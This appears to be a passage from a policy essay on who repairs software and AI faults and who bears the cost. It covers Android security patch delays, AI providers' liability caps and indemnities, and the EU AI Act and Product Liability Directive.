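The firm that can write a fix often can't install it on products people already own. Android is an unusually clear example because Google publishes security fixes on a schedule, and researchers can check when, or whether, each phone gets them.

### The route of one Android fix

One such fix was for CVE-2023-20946, a flaw in Android's Bluetooth settings. *50 Shades of Support* (Acar, Tuncay and colleagues, presented in 2024) classes the flaw as critical because an attacker could exploit it remotely without the owner doing anything.

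A repair like this begins when a researcher, inside or outside Google, reports a flaw privately. Google's engineers then confirm the flaw, rate its severity, and write and test a fix, according to Android Authority's *Google wants to make Android phones safer* (2025). Google pays for that work and for some of the reports. By the end of 2018, it had paid people who reported flaws more than $3 million in total, according to 9to5Google.

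Google then shares the fix with its partners ahead of the monthly bulletin. If a flaw is in a chip's own code, the chip maker has to write and pay for the repair instead. The Bluetooth flaw was in Android itself, so handset makers had to do most of the remaining work. They merge each fix into their own modified versions of Android and test the result. Samsung may have to prepare about 20,000 variations of one update to cover every combination of model, country and network operator. Updates for phones sold under an operator's brand usually also need the operator's approval. The owner then has to install the update.

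Samsung listed the Galaxy Z Fold3 among its phones with monthly updates. When Acar and colleagues checked, most versions were getting them, but four American versions had received nothing for almost ten months. Those phones never received the Bluetooth fix or the fixes for 141 other known flaws, five of them critical.

The owner gains most from a repair and usually pays nothing extra for it. Google gains too, since it earns from its app store and other services for as long as people use their phones. The operator collects a monthly fee, so it has some interest in keeping the phone working. The chip maker and the handset maker have already made their sale. Repairing an old phone protects their reputations, but they might earn more if the owner bought a new one.

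Much of the cost of an update is also the same however many people own the phone. Suppose an update costs a handset maker $500,000 per model. That comes to 5 cents per phone if ten million people use the model, but $5 per phone if only 100,000 do. We therefore expect handset makers to neglect their less popular models.

Google tried to make Android updates cheaper with Project Treble, which separated Android from the software specific to each device so that a handset maker could update one without rewriting the other. But the change moved some of the cost to chip makers, as Malchev, Dsouza and Bhora (2020) explain in *Treble Plus One Equals Four* on Google's developer blog. Three years after launching a chip, a chip maker might have to support six combinations of Android and device software, and the expense limited how long it would support the chip. Google then changed its requirements so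 that chip makers could reuse the same software for longer, and Qualcomm's new chips got four years of security updates. A handset maker that wants to keep supporting a phone after the chip maker has stopped will struggle to repair flaws in the chip's code.

Google can also update some parts of Android without going through the other firms. By the time of the 2024 study, it could update 25 components this way through its Play system.

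### How many phones went without fixes

*Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem* (Thomas, Beresford and Rice, 2015) was the first large study of the problem. The Cambridge study used data from 20,400 devices whose owners had installed a research app, and checked each device's software against 11 critical flaws that affected all makers' phones. Between July 2011 and July 2015, an average of 87.7% of devices were exposed to at least one of the flaws. This figure excludes devices that might have received a fix without changing to a version known to be safe. The average device received only 1.26 updates a year.

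Thomas and colleagues also gave each maker a score out of 10:

score = 4f + 3u + 6/(1 + e^m)

Here f is the share of the maker's devices free of known critical flaws, u is the share running the newest version of Android that the maker has shipped on any device, and m is the average number of known flaws that the maker has not fixed on any device. For Android as a whole, f was 0.123, u was 0.052 and m was 0.53, which gives a score of 2.87. Google's Nexus devices scored 5.17, and LG scored highest among the other makers, at 3.97.

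On any given day, an average of only about 0.5 flaws had no fix on any phone, yet nearly nine in ten phones were exposed. Fixes generally existed but didn't reach most of the people who needed them.

Thomas and colleagues concluded that the handset makers were the main bottleneck. Once a new version appeared on one phone of a given model, half of that model's phones had it within 30 days. Across all Android phones, a new version took 350 days to reach half of them. Owners and operators therefore seemed able to move quickly once the maker had supplied the new version, although the sample was too small to measure each operator's effect separately.

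They explained the makers' neglect by comparing Android security to a "market for lemons", a lemon being American slang for a bad used car. If buyers can't tell a good car from a lemon, they won't pay extra for a good one, so sellers have little reason to offer it. Similarly, a handset maker knows more than its customers about whether a phone is secure and how long it will get updates. In 2018 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that support periods varied widely even among similar phones from the same maker, and that buyers often struggled to find out how long a phone would be supported.

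The 87.7% figure measures missing repairs rather than harm, because an exposed phone hasn't necessarily been hacked. The volunteers' phones ran somewhat newer software than Android phones in general, which suggests the true figure was, if anything, higher.

### Updates with missing patches

Google addressed the information problem mainly through the patch date that handset makers set on each phone. In 2018 Security Research Labs, a German security company, tested whether the dates were true. In *Mind the Gap*, Lell and Nohl (2018) presented a method for finding patches in a phone's finished software without the source code.

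Nohl's team found that many phone makers had skipped security patches that the patch dates on their phones implied were installed. Some phones lacked up to a dozen important patches, according to TechRadar's *Is your Android phone hiding security updates from you?* A few makers had moved the date forward by several months without installing any patches, which Nohl called "deliberate deception", though he said it was uncommon.

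The first results overstated how many patches Android phones were missing. Two months later, Schlabs (2018) acknowledged in *The Android ecosystem contains a hidden patch gap* that some tests had counted a patch as missing when the maker had only modified it. The company had also mixed makers' official software with versions built by hobbyists. It added that a few missing patches are usually not enough for someone to take over a phone remotely.

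Patching then improved. In *The Android patch ecosystem*, Schlabs and Lell (2020) reported that official releases from major makers lacked an average of 0.7 critical or high-severity patches in 2018 and fewer than 0.3 in 2019. Nokia and Google, which made few changes to Android and had fewer models to maintain, were especially fast. Makers also tended to patch the Android versions most common on their phones first, as would be expected if patching a version costs about the same however many phones run it.

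### What fragmentation does not explain

Slow updates are usually blamed on fragmentation, the many Android versions, models and operators each fix must pass through, and this is clearly part of the problem. The FTC found that makers' customisation of Android raised the time and cost of updates, according to Inside Privacy. *Deploying Android Security Updates*, by Jones, Yen and colleagues, studied 1,953 announcements by the four largest American operators from 2015 to 2019. Makers and operators took a median of 24 days to release a fix after Google published it, and owners took another 11 to install it. Phones with Treble got fixes about a week sooner than phones without it.

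But fragmentation can't easily explain why one company updates some of its own phones more often than others. Acar and colleagues collected about 367,000 official update records from 2014 to 2023, covering 599 devices from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and Google. About 97% of the records are for Samsung devices, so the evidence is much stronger for Samsung than for the other companies. They found that Samsung updates its phones on three schedules and often moves phones to a slower one as they age.

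| Samsung's schedule | Average number of updates | Median time between updates | Average delay after Google's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 33 | 30 days | 25 days |
| Quarterly | 9 | 53 days | 42 days |
| Twice a year | 4 | 91 days | 62 days |

Phones on slower schedules get fewer updates, as planned, but each update also arrives later. Samsung chooses the schedule and often ties it to the phone's price. Jones and colleagues found that a model's age made little difference to the delay, so older phones don't seem to be much harder to update. The delay is more likely because Samsung gives phones on slower schedules lower priority.

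Updates also varied by country. Among Samsung phones on the monthly schedule, those in the five best-served countries, which included Luxembourg and India, received about 38 updates, delayed by roughly 20 days. Phones in the five worst-served countries, all in Latin America and the Caribbean, received about 16 over a similar period, delayed by roughly 50 days. Operators don't appear to be the main cause, because monthly updates for their own versions arrived on average only three days later than updates for other versions.

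Updates also varied by maker. Google's Pixel phones received every monthly update without delay, while Oppo's devices received an average of eight updates over their supported life and Xiaomi's only three. Part of Google's advantage comes from having just ten phones to support, against Samsung's 158. Google helped fund the study and employs one of its authors, but the records are public, so others can check them.

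Acar and colleagues could not say why a particular country or model fares badly, because the makers don't explain their decisions. *Unveiling the Global Landscape of Android Security Updates* (Deng, Acar and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by some of the same researchers, traced delays both to fragmentation and to problems specific to each maker. It used 567,000 records for 904 devices from six makers in 98 countries.

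### What Google demanded from handset makers

Anyone can use Android's source code, but a handset maker needs Google's approval to include the Play Store and Google's other apps. Few phones outside China would sell without them, so Google has great bargaining power. In October 2018, The Verge obtained a contract that showed how Google used that power.

The contract covered phones and tablets launched after 31 January 2018 that more than 100,000 people had activated. A maker had to provide security updates for at least two years, with at least four in the first year and no stated minimum in the second. At the end of each month, a covered device had to have fixes for every flaw Google had identified more than 90 days earlier. The duty applied to 75% of a maker's covered models from July 2018 and to all of them from January 2019. If a maker fell behind, Google could withhold approval of that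 maker's future phones.

Android Authority pointed out in *Google's contract with OEMs now says 2 years of Android updates mandatory* (2018) that this penalty could put a company out of the Android business, but wondered how strictly Google would enforce it. The contract covered phones sold in Europe. The Verge thought Google's terms elsewhere were probably similar but could not confirm it. BetaNews noted in *Leaked documents show Google now requires OEMs to provide 2 years* that phone makers had to provide only security fixes, not new versions of Android.

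In the last quarter of 2018, 84% more devices received a security update than a year earlier. Google credited the new contracts, but also Treble and two programmes for better-supported phones, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from the contracts. Jones and colleagues warn that a phone can receive an update and still be months behind.

By about 2020, Google was reporting that around 80% of its partners' popular models received updates within 90 days, according to *I made a bet with Google (and lost)* (2022), a blog post by a critic of Google's update policies. The figure covered more than 800 models with over 100,000 users each. Some were probably too old for the contract to cover, but if it had applied to all of them, about a fifth would have been in breach.

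Jones and colleagues found that the typical delay hardly changed between 2015 and 2019, but this doesn't show that the contracts failed. A 90-day deadline has little effect on a maker that already takes 24 days. The deadline matters most for phones that would otherwise get no fix, and those phones don't appear in a study of announced updates.

The contracts probably helped owners of popular phones from the slowest makers, although nobody seems to have measured by how much. A good test would compare updates for models just above 100,000 users with updates for models just below. If the contracts helped, updates should be noticeably better for the models above 100,000.

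### The rules for phones today

Google has since made the work easier for handset makers. In 2025 it began reserving most monthly bulletins for the flaws that attackers are most likely to use, and moved most other fixes to a larger release every three months. The July 2025 bulletin listed no flaws and the September one listed 119. Makers now have fewer updates to prepare, but they learn about many flaws several months before the public does. The developers of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, worry that details could leak to attackers in the meantime.

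Since June 2025, the EU's ecodesign regulation for phones and tablets has required makers that provide updates to offer them free for at least five years after they stop selling a model. Security fixes must reach owners within four months of the release of the underlying Android code, a looser deadline than the one in Google's contract. However, the regulation doesn't clearly require makers to provide any updates.

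The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, should close much of that gap. From December 2027, manufacturers of new products will have to deal with security flaws throughout a support period that is normally at least five years. Reporting duties started on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send more detail within 72 hours. It must also file a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

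For a Samsung phone, these duties fall on Samsung, even when Google or Qualcomm wrote the faulty code. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a rule like this can lead the core vendor to invest less in safety. Phones seem less vulnerable to that problem because Samsung can't write a fix for Qualcomm's proprietary code. A handset maker that has to support its phones for five years has a strong reason to choose a chip maker that will support its chips for as long.

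### Repairing a hosted model

When an AI provider runs a model on its own computers, it can repair the model for every integrator at once by retraining it or adding a filter. Thousands of products may have the change the same day, without any handset maker having to merge it or any owner having to install it. The nearest equivalent in phones is Google's direct updates to parts of Android.

But a change that improves the model can break a product built on it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave GPT-4 the same 50 programming problems in March and June 2023. The share of answers that ran without any editing fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, it did better than the March version. A product that ran the code automatically would have failed, even though a person reading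 the answer would barely have noticed the change.

Providers often let integrators stay on an existing version of a model for a while, which protects their products by giving them time to test a new version before switching. But an integrator that stays on the old version also keeps its faults, as a handset maker does with an old version of Android. Unlike the handset maker, the integrator can't stay on it forever, because the provider will eventually switch it off.

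After the provider pays to repair a fault, each integrator has to pay to retest its own product. Suppose the repair costs the provider $1 million and each of 1,000 integrators spends $20,000 on retesting. Together the integrators spend $20 million, and many of them may never have been affected by the fault. A company that sells an AI scribe might have to ask doctors to review thousands of sentences again. It could reasonably prefer a fault it knows about to a new model it hasn't tested.

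The integrator may also know less about the change than a handset maker would. Google's bulletins list each flaw, and a patch usually alters a limited amount of code. Retraining a model can change its behaviour in ways even the provider hasn't noticed, so the integrator can't safely limit its tests to the fault the provider meant to fix.

### Repairing copies of an open-weight model

If Moonshot found a serious fault in Kimi K3, it could publish corrected weights, but each company that had downloaded the model would have to learn about the fault, replace its copy, repeat any fine-tuning and test its product again. These companies would be in much the same position as a handset maker that has heavily modified Android, except that Moonshot has nothing like the Play Store to withhold from a company that ignores the fix.

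More American companies are now in this position. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026), an article in The Record, describes a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. The chairs found that startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

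The warning about removal is plausible, since a company that has customised a model and built products around it would have to redo much of that work to switch to another. But the same is true of American open-weight models, so replacing Chinese models with American ones wouldn't by itself make repairs easier. The chairs are mainly concerned about where the models come from, and here a downloaded copy has one advantage over a hosted model, because its developer can't alter it or switch it off from abroad.

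Airbnb can probably afford the engineers to repair its own copy of the model without waiting for the provider, but a small scribe company may not be able to. The scribe company also has less outside help than a small handset maker. Google tells handset makers about flaws in advance and supplies the fixes, and outsiders can inspect a phone's software for a particular patch. A retrained model contains no separate patch, so the only way to check a repair is to test how the model behaves.

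Some companies avoid part of this work by renting access to an open-weight model from a hosting firm. The host can install corrected weights for all its customers at once, but it didn't train the model and may know little more than they do about its faults.

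## What AI contracts say about who pays for harm

If a fault in a model causes harm, the integrator may try to recover the cost from the model provider. How much it can recover depends first on their contract. For a small integrator, that contract is usually the provider's standard terms, which large providers publish online.

### The standard terms of three providers

A liability cap is a contract clause that limits how much one party can owe the other. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limited each party's liability to the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. The cap applied even to negligence and defective products, as far as the law allowed. The terms also ruled out claims for indirect losses, such as lost profits and goodwill.

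OpenAI set the same 12-month cap in the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, except for wilful misconduct and gross negligence (extreme carelessness). The version that took effect in January 2026 has the same exceptions, as quoted in *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. Google Cloud, which sells access to Google's Gemini models, also caps its liability at 12 months' fees. For free services, the cap is $5,000, according to ConductAtlas' *Free Services liability capped at $5,000* (2026).

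A 12-month cap can be less than a year's fees. It counts only fees the customer has already paid, so a company that spends $100,000 a year and suffers a loss two months into the contract could claim at most about $16,700. The cap also covers the contract as a whole, so three failures in one year would not triple it.

The integrator may not get even that much, because the providers don't promise correct answers. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and does not warrant that outputs are "accurate, complete or error-free". OpenAI goes slightly further in the May 2025 agreement and promises that its services will match their documentation. But it doesn't guarantee that outputs will be accurate or that it will correct defects, and it disclaims liability for customer content, which includes the model's outputs. If a model writes a false clinical note while otherwise working as documented, the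 company that built the scribe may have no claim against the provider.

Anthropic and OpenAI both leave the checking to the integrator, who is their customer. Anthropic makes its customers responsible for deciding whether outputs suit their purpose and where a person should review them, and requires them to warn their own users to check factual claims independently. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make the customer responsible for what OpenAI's agents do on its behalf and for setting suitable limits on them. The terms also state that OpenAI does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating illness.

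These clauses resemble the assumptions of use that car suppliers write, but they are much less precise. The camera supplier in the earlier example told the carmaker that the brakes had to wait 0.2 seconds, which the carmaker could test. An AI scribe company has no similar test for whether it has arranged human review "where appropriate". It may not even know which uses OpenAI meant. A tool that only drafts notes is probably not diagnosing anyone, but a version that also suggests possible illnesses might be.

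Google has used a simpler rule for some customers, banning certain uses outright. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) barred developers from using the service in clinical practice or to give medical advice. A machine-written summary by ConductAtlas indicates that this ban was still in place in 2026. Google Cloud's separate terms forbid "high-risk activities", and ConductAtlas recorded that Google extended those restrictions to AI agents in October 2026. A ban can prevent harm if customers obey it, but if they don't, it mainly protects the provider, which can point out that the customer broke the contract.

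### Copyright and other kinds of harm

The providers give customers much more protection against copyright claims. All three offer paying customers an indemnity, which is a promise to cover their losses if someone sues them because a model's output infringes that person's intellectual property. Anthropic and OpenAI don't apply the cap to this indemnity, so an integrator that lost a $5 million copyright case could recover the whole sum if none of the exclusions applied. If the same integrator owed $5 million because a wrong output injured someone, it could recover at most a year's fees.

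JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* reported that Microsoft, Adobe, IBM, OpenAI and Google had all introduced copyright protection for customers by the time Anthropic did, near the end of 2023. Google limits its protection to services on a published list. In April 2026, that list included the generally available versions of Gemini but not early test versions (Google Cloud, 2026).

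Providers will accept a large and uncertain risk in some circumstances. Copyright risk may be easier for them to accept because they chose the training data, which their customers can't inspect, and because copyright owners were likely to sue them anyway. Harm from a wrong answer depends more on what the integrator does with it. A false sentence in a draft that a doctor corrects does almost no harm, while the same sentence could be fatal in a system that orders drugs automatically. This is a reasonable argument against covering every harm, but a weaker one against covering errors that the model also makes when tested alone.

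The exclusions give customers some reason to be careful. Under OpenAI's terms, a customer loses the copyright indemnity if it disabled or ignored the relevant filters or safety features. A provider could offer something similar for injuries, such as covering part of the loss if the scribe company kept certain safeguards on and had a doctor review each note. Both firms would then have a reason to reduce the risk of injury. None of the three providers offers this in its standard terms.

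Other exclusions are harder for an integrator to avoid. OpenAI also withdraws the indemnity when a customer modifies the output or combines it with another firm's products. Anthropic excludes claims to the extent they arise from such a combination. Almost every AI application combines a model with something else, so integrators may have less protection than the announcements suggest.

Customers also make promises to providers, and some of these are far broader. Under the May 2025 agreement, customers must cover OpenAI's losses from any third-party claim related to their applications, not just copyright claims. The cap doesn't apply to this obligation either. If a patient sued OpenAI over a scribe's note and won $5 million, OpenAI could demand the full amount and its legal costs from the scribe company. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older version of the contract, had a similar clause. Google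 Cloud's October 2026 terms also make customers cover claims arising from their applications, according to ConductAtlas.

Anthropic asks less of its customers, who must cover claims related to the data they send or to uses that break its rules. A wrong note might still fall under this clause, since the scribe company sent Anthropic the conversation that the note describes, but the company could dispute that.

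### Following a $5 million loss

Suppose a scribe company pays a model provider $100,000 a year and charges a hospital $300,000 a year for the finished tool. The model puts a false statement in a patient's note, and the hospital loses $5 million. Assume that the hospital has a valid claim against the scribe company, that the loss counts as direct, and that the provider has capped its liability to the scribe company at $100,000. Who bears the loss then depends on whether the scribe company has capped its own liability to the hospital, and on whether the provider owes anything for an inaccurate output.

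| Scribe company's contract with the hospital | Does the provider owe anything? | Hospital bears | Scribe company bears | Provider bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | Yes, up to its cap | $0 | $4.9 million | $100,000 |
| No cap | No | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| Cap of $300,000 | Yes, up to its cap | $4.7 million | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Cap of $300,000 | No | $4.7 million | $300,000 | $0 |

The provider never bears more than 2% of the loss. The scribe company bears nearly all the rest if it promised the hospital full compensation; otherwise, the hospital does. Carmakers, by contrast, often try to recover the whole cost of a recall from the supplier.

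Even under a contract without a cap, the hospital can recover only what the scribe company can pay. If the company has $1 million in assets and recovers $100,000 from the provider, the hospital gets $1.1 million and still loses $3.9 million. The scribe company would be bankrupt, leaving nobody to fix the tool.

The same limit weakens integrators' promises to providers. If the patient sued the provider and won, the provider could demand $5 million from the scribe company but would collect only about $1 million. A provider with many small customers therefore can't rely on indemnities to remove all its risk.

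Some software companies also pass the provider's warnings on to their own customers. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from three software agreements that binds the buyer to Anthropic's current terms and repeats the warning that factual statements may be false. Three agreements are too few to show how common this is. A hospital that signed such a contract would have agreed to terms between Anthropic and the software company, and Anthropic can change those terms with 30 days' notice.

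### Where the 88% figure comes from

People who write about AI contracts often cite an 88% figure, which some accounts give as the share of AI vendors that cap their liability at one month's fees. If so, the three large providers, which cap theirs at a year's fees, would be unusually generous.

The original figure, from Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, is that 88% of AI vendors in TermScout's data had a liability cap, whatever its size. TermScout is a company that assesses how fair technology contracts are. The article doesn't mention one month's fees. It states that AI vendors often set their caps below industry norms, but gives no amounts.

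Mack also compared AI vendors with sellers of software as a service, meaning software that customers pay for by subscription and use online.

| Contract term | AI vendors | Software as a service |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Promises that the product will match its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

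AI vendors are only slightly more likely than other software companies to cap their liability. The larger difference is that they promise less. The size of the cap hardly matters when a contract contains few promises, because the customer will have trouble showing that the vendor broke one.

The data probably reflects application companies more than model providers. Only 33% of the AI vendors offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims. The largest model providers all offer one, so most of the sample must be other firms. Mack calls the data "a sampling" of contracts and doesn't give its size.

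### How ordinary software contracts compare

The providers' caps are normal for online software. Common Paper's *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* analyses 16,140 signed agreements from 2,223 companies, including contracts for online software, confidentiality agreements and agreements with early users. In the year to June 2026, 96% of the online software contracts capped liability at the amount of the customer's fees. Another 2.5% capped it at half the fees, down from 7% in 2024.

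These companies all started from Common Paper's free template, so software contracts in general are probably more varied. But caps tied to fees didn't begin with AI. Software companies have reason to want them, because a single error in a cheap program can cost a customer far more than the program did.

AI has changed the clauses about accuracy more than the liability cap. By 2026, about 20% of the contracts for online software included a negotiated change specific to AI, up from under 4% in 2024. Many of these changes concern the use of customers' data for training. Others make the customer solely responsible for the accuracy of outputs, or hold the customer responsible for what the AI produces on the grounds that the customer controls how it behaves.

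That reasoning is only partly right for an AI scribe. The scribe company writes the model's instructions and may fine-tune it, but doesn't control its original training. The hospital has even less control over the model.

Another reason AI companies promise less is practical. A payroll program that calculates the wrong tax has failed to do what its documentation describes. The documentation for a general-purpose model can't define the correct note for every consultation, so a vendor would struggle to write a promise that a court could apply. The vendor could still promise a measured result, such as an error rate below a stated level on an agreed set of recordings. A scribe company knows how its product is used well enough to offer that to a hospital, but a model provider would struggle to do so for thousands of different products.

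### What larger buyers can negotiate

Large buyers don't have to accept the standard terms, but few of their contracts are public. In January 2026 ServiceNow, which sells business software, signed a three-year deal to build OpenAI's models into its products. SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026) reported that the companies did not disclose the terms. OpenAI's agreement for American government buyers shows a small concession, a refund of unused fees if OpenAI discontinues a service they have paid for.

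Ordinary software contracts give some idea of what buyers ask for. In Common Paper's data for 2026, 6.9% of contracts for online software set a higher liability cap for particular claims, such as a breach of privacy, most often at twice the fees. Some claims had no cap in 10.2% of contracts, up from 1.1% a year earlier, though these were mostly extreme cases such as fraud or gross negligence.

Neither change would have helped the scribe company much. With a cap of five times its fees, it could have recovered $500,000, a tenth of the loss. Removing the cap for gross negligence would have helped only if the company could prove that the provider had been extremely careless, and a single false note is unlikely to prove that.

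A large buyer gets a higher cap without negotiating. An integrator that pays $10 million a year has a cap of $10 million, twice the loss in the example. The standard cap is worst for companies that use a model lightly for something dangerous, because their fees are low. If the scribe company moved to a model at half the price, its cap would fall to $50,000, but a false note could do as much harm as before. A company that downloads an open-weight model for free pays no fees, so a cap based on fees would let it recover nothing.

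Small customers may still benefit from what large ones negotiate. If a provider owed ServiceNow tens of millions of dollars for a fault, it would have a stronger reason to find that fault before release, which would also help the scribe company if it used the same model. This helps only with faults that both products share, since ServiceNow has no reason to demand better clinical notes.

### Whether a cap reduces safety effort

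A provider that pays 2% of a loss may make more than 2% of the effort to prevent it, because customers can also pay for safety through the price.

Suppose 1,000 integrators are in the scribe company's position, and each has a 1% chance per year of a $5 million loss. The provider could halve that chance by spending $10 million a year. This would prevent an expected $25 million in losses each year, so the spending is worthwhile overall. But because of the cap, the provider would save only $500,000 in payments to customers.

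If the integrators have no caps in their own contracts, each would save an expected $24,500 a year from the improvement. The provider could raise its price by $15,000, collect $15 million and cover its costs, and every integrator would still be better off. Safety would be the same as if the provider were liable for everything. The cap would affect who pays for the remaining losses, but it wouldn't reduce the effort to prevent them.

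A low cap on the provider's liability can improve safety, because the integrator then has a strong reason to test its product and limit what the model can do. A provider that had to pay for every loss from a thousand applications would probably raise its prices sharply or ban risky uses, as Google did with medical uses of the Gemini API.

However, the provider can sell the improvement only if its customers can tell that it works. In the example, the improvement would change a scribe company's expected record from one disaster in a hundred years to one in two hundred, a difference no company could see in its own experience. The provider might notice it, since losses across all its customers would fall from about ten a year to five, but only if the customers reported them. The scribe company could test for minor errors instead, but those may be a poor guide to the rare serious ones. If customers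 can't tell whether a safeguard works, a provider that spends nothing can make the same claims as one that spends $10 million.

The sale also becomes harder if the integrator has capped its own liability. If the scribe company's contract with the hospital caps its liability at $300,000, the safer model would save it an expected $1,000 a year, so it wouldn't pay $15,000 more for that model. The other $23,500 in expected savings would go to the hospital. To get those savings, the hospital would have to ask for the safer model and pay the scribe company extra, and the scribe company would have to buy the model and keep using it. A hospital can't make sure that happens if it can't find out which version of the scribe it has.

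A model that a customer chose carefully may later get worse. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement lets the company update its services and requires it to notify customers only if an update materially reduces what the services can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract. That is far too short for a scribe company to repeat a clinical test with thousands of sentences, and OpenAI might not have to notify customers of a change that made notes slightly less reliable.

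Prices give a provider no incentive to protect people who aren't its customers. A business hacked by someone using an AI model has usually never bought anything from the model's provider, and the provider's customers may even prefer a model that is better at hacking. Higher liability caps in those customers' contracts wouldn't help the hacked business, because the contracts only cover what the provider owes the customers.

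The published terms also can't explain why some providers work harder on safety than others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all use roughly the same liability cap, which is close to the one most software companies use. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of a model that anyone can download, even though no customer had paid it to. Reputation, fear of regulation and the founders' own views could all affect such decisions. The chance of a lawsuit from an injured person who never signed the contract could also affect them, because the cap doesn't directly protect the provider against that person's claims.

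## Which firm the law holds responsible

The contract between a model provider and an integrator doesn't bind injured people or regulators, so the law can hold either firm responsible regardless of the contract's terms.

Lawmakers can impose duties that apply before anything goes wrong, such as testing a product or documenting its limits. A regulator can then fine a firm that neglects them, even if no harm follows. Lawmakers can also impose liability, which lets people claim compensation after harm has occurred. Under a negligence rule, the injured person must show that the firm was careless. Under strict liability, the firm pays for harm from a defective product however careful it was.

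Duties and liability can each apply to the core vendor, the integrator or both. Duties work best when a regulator knows in advance what a firm should do. Liability leaves that decision to the firm, but it does little to motivate a firm that doesn't expect a lawsuit or couldn't pay if it lost one.

### What the AI Act requires of each firm

The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Under Article 53, a provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties unless they are among the most capable, so a company that builds on a small open model may receive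 less information.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack.

A code of practice explains how providers can meet these duties. It asks them to assign four responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code divides these responsibilities within the provider rather than between the provider and its customers.

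An integrator's duties depend on what its product is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists sorting CVs for recruiters as a high-risk use of AI. A company that builds software for this on another firm's model and sells it under its own name is the provider of a high-risk system. It has to manage the system's risks, test it, keep records and make human oversight possible, whoever trained the model.

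Article 25 covers firms that take over a system already on the market. Such a firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

For example, a recruitment agency that turned a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants would take on the provider's duties for that tool. The chatbot's original provider would still have to cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly forbidden anyone to turn its system into a high-risk one. A core vendor can therefore avoid some work by forbidding risky uses.

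Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the suppliers will give. This resembles the car industry's development interface agreement but is much less detailed.

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amending law postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline of 2 August (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). National authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but they can't use them until governments have set up those authorities (Data Protection Report, 2026).

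Until December 2027, the Act requires more of a model provider than of a company that builds a hiring tool. Starting with model providers is probably the better order, because in the model by Laufer and colleagues only a weak rule on integrators backfires. But it leaves a long period when the Act requires nobody to test the finished hiring tool.

### Claims for defective software in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. The revision extends the directive to AI and other software and lets people claim for psychological harm (Covington, 2025). EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

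Under the directive, software inside a product counts as a component. If a defective component makes the finished product defective, an injured person can claim against the makers of both. The firms are jointly and severally liable, which means each is liable for the full amount, although the person can collect it only once.

Suppose again that a scribe company has assets of only €1 million, and that a false note injures a patient. If a court holds both the company and its model provider liable for €5 million, the patient can collect the whole sum from the provider. The provider can try to recover some or all of it from the scribe company, but it will still lose at least €4 million because the company has only €1 million. The cap in their contract doesn't protect the provider from the patient's claim, since the directive bars manufacturers from limiting by contract what they owe an injured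 person. The provider therefore has a good reason to check how its customers use the model and whether they have insurance.

However, such a case against the provider would be hard to win. The patient would have to prove that the model was defective and that this made the scribe defective. A component maker also has a defence if the fault lay in the finished product's design or in the instructions that product's manufacturer gave it. A provider would presumably blame the scribe company's prompts and missing checks. This could be a strong defence, because experiments have found the same model to be safe in one product and harmful in another.

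The directive makes claims somewhat easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or its link to the harm when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make these presumptions easier to obtain. Countries can also differ on whether a manufacturer escapes liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered when the product went on sale. Germany keeps this defence, while Finland excludes it. The defence could help model providers, who sometimes learn what a model can do only after releasing it.

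ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that, under the directive, a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. A hospital that lost €5 million this way would have to rely on its contract and other national law to recover it.

Adoption was slow. The table gives Reed Smith's count from late summer 2026.

| Progress | Countries |
|---|---|
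| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
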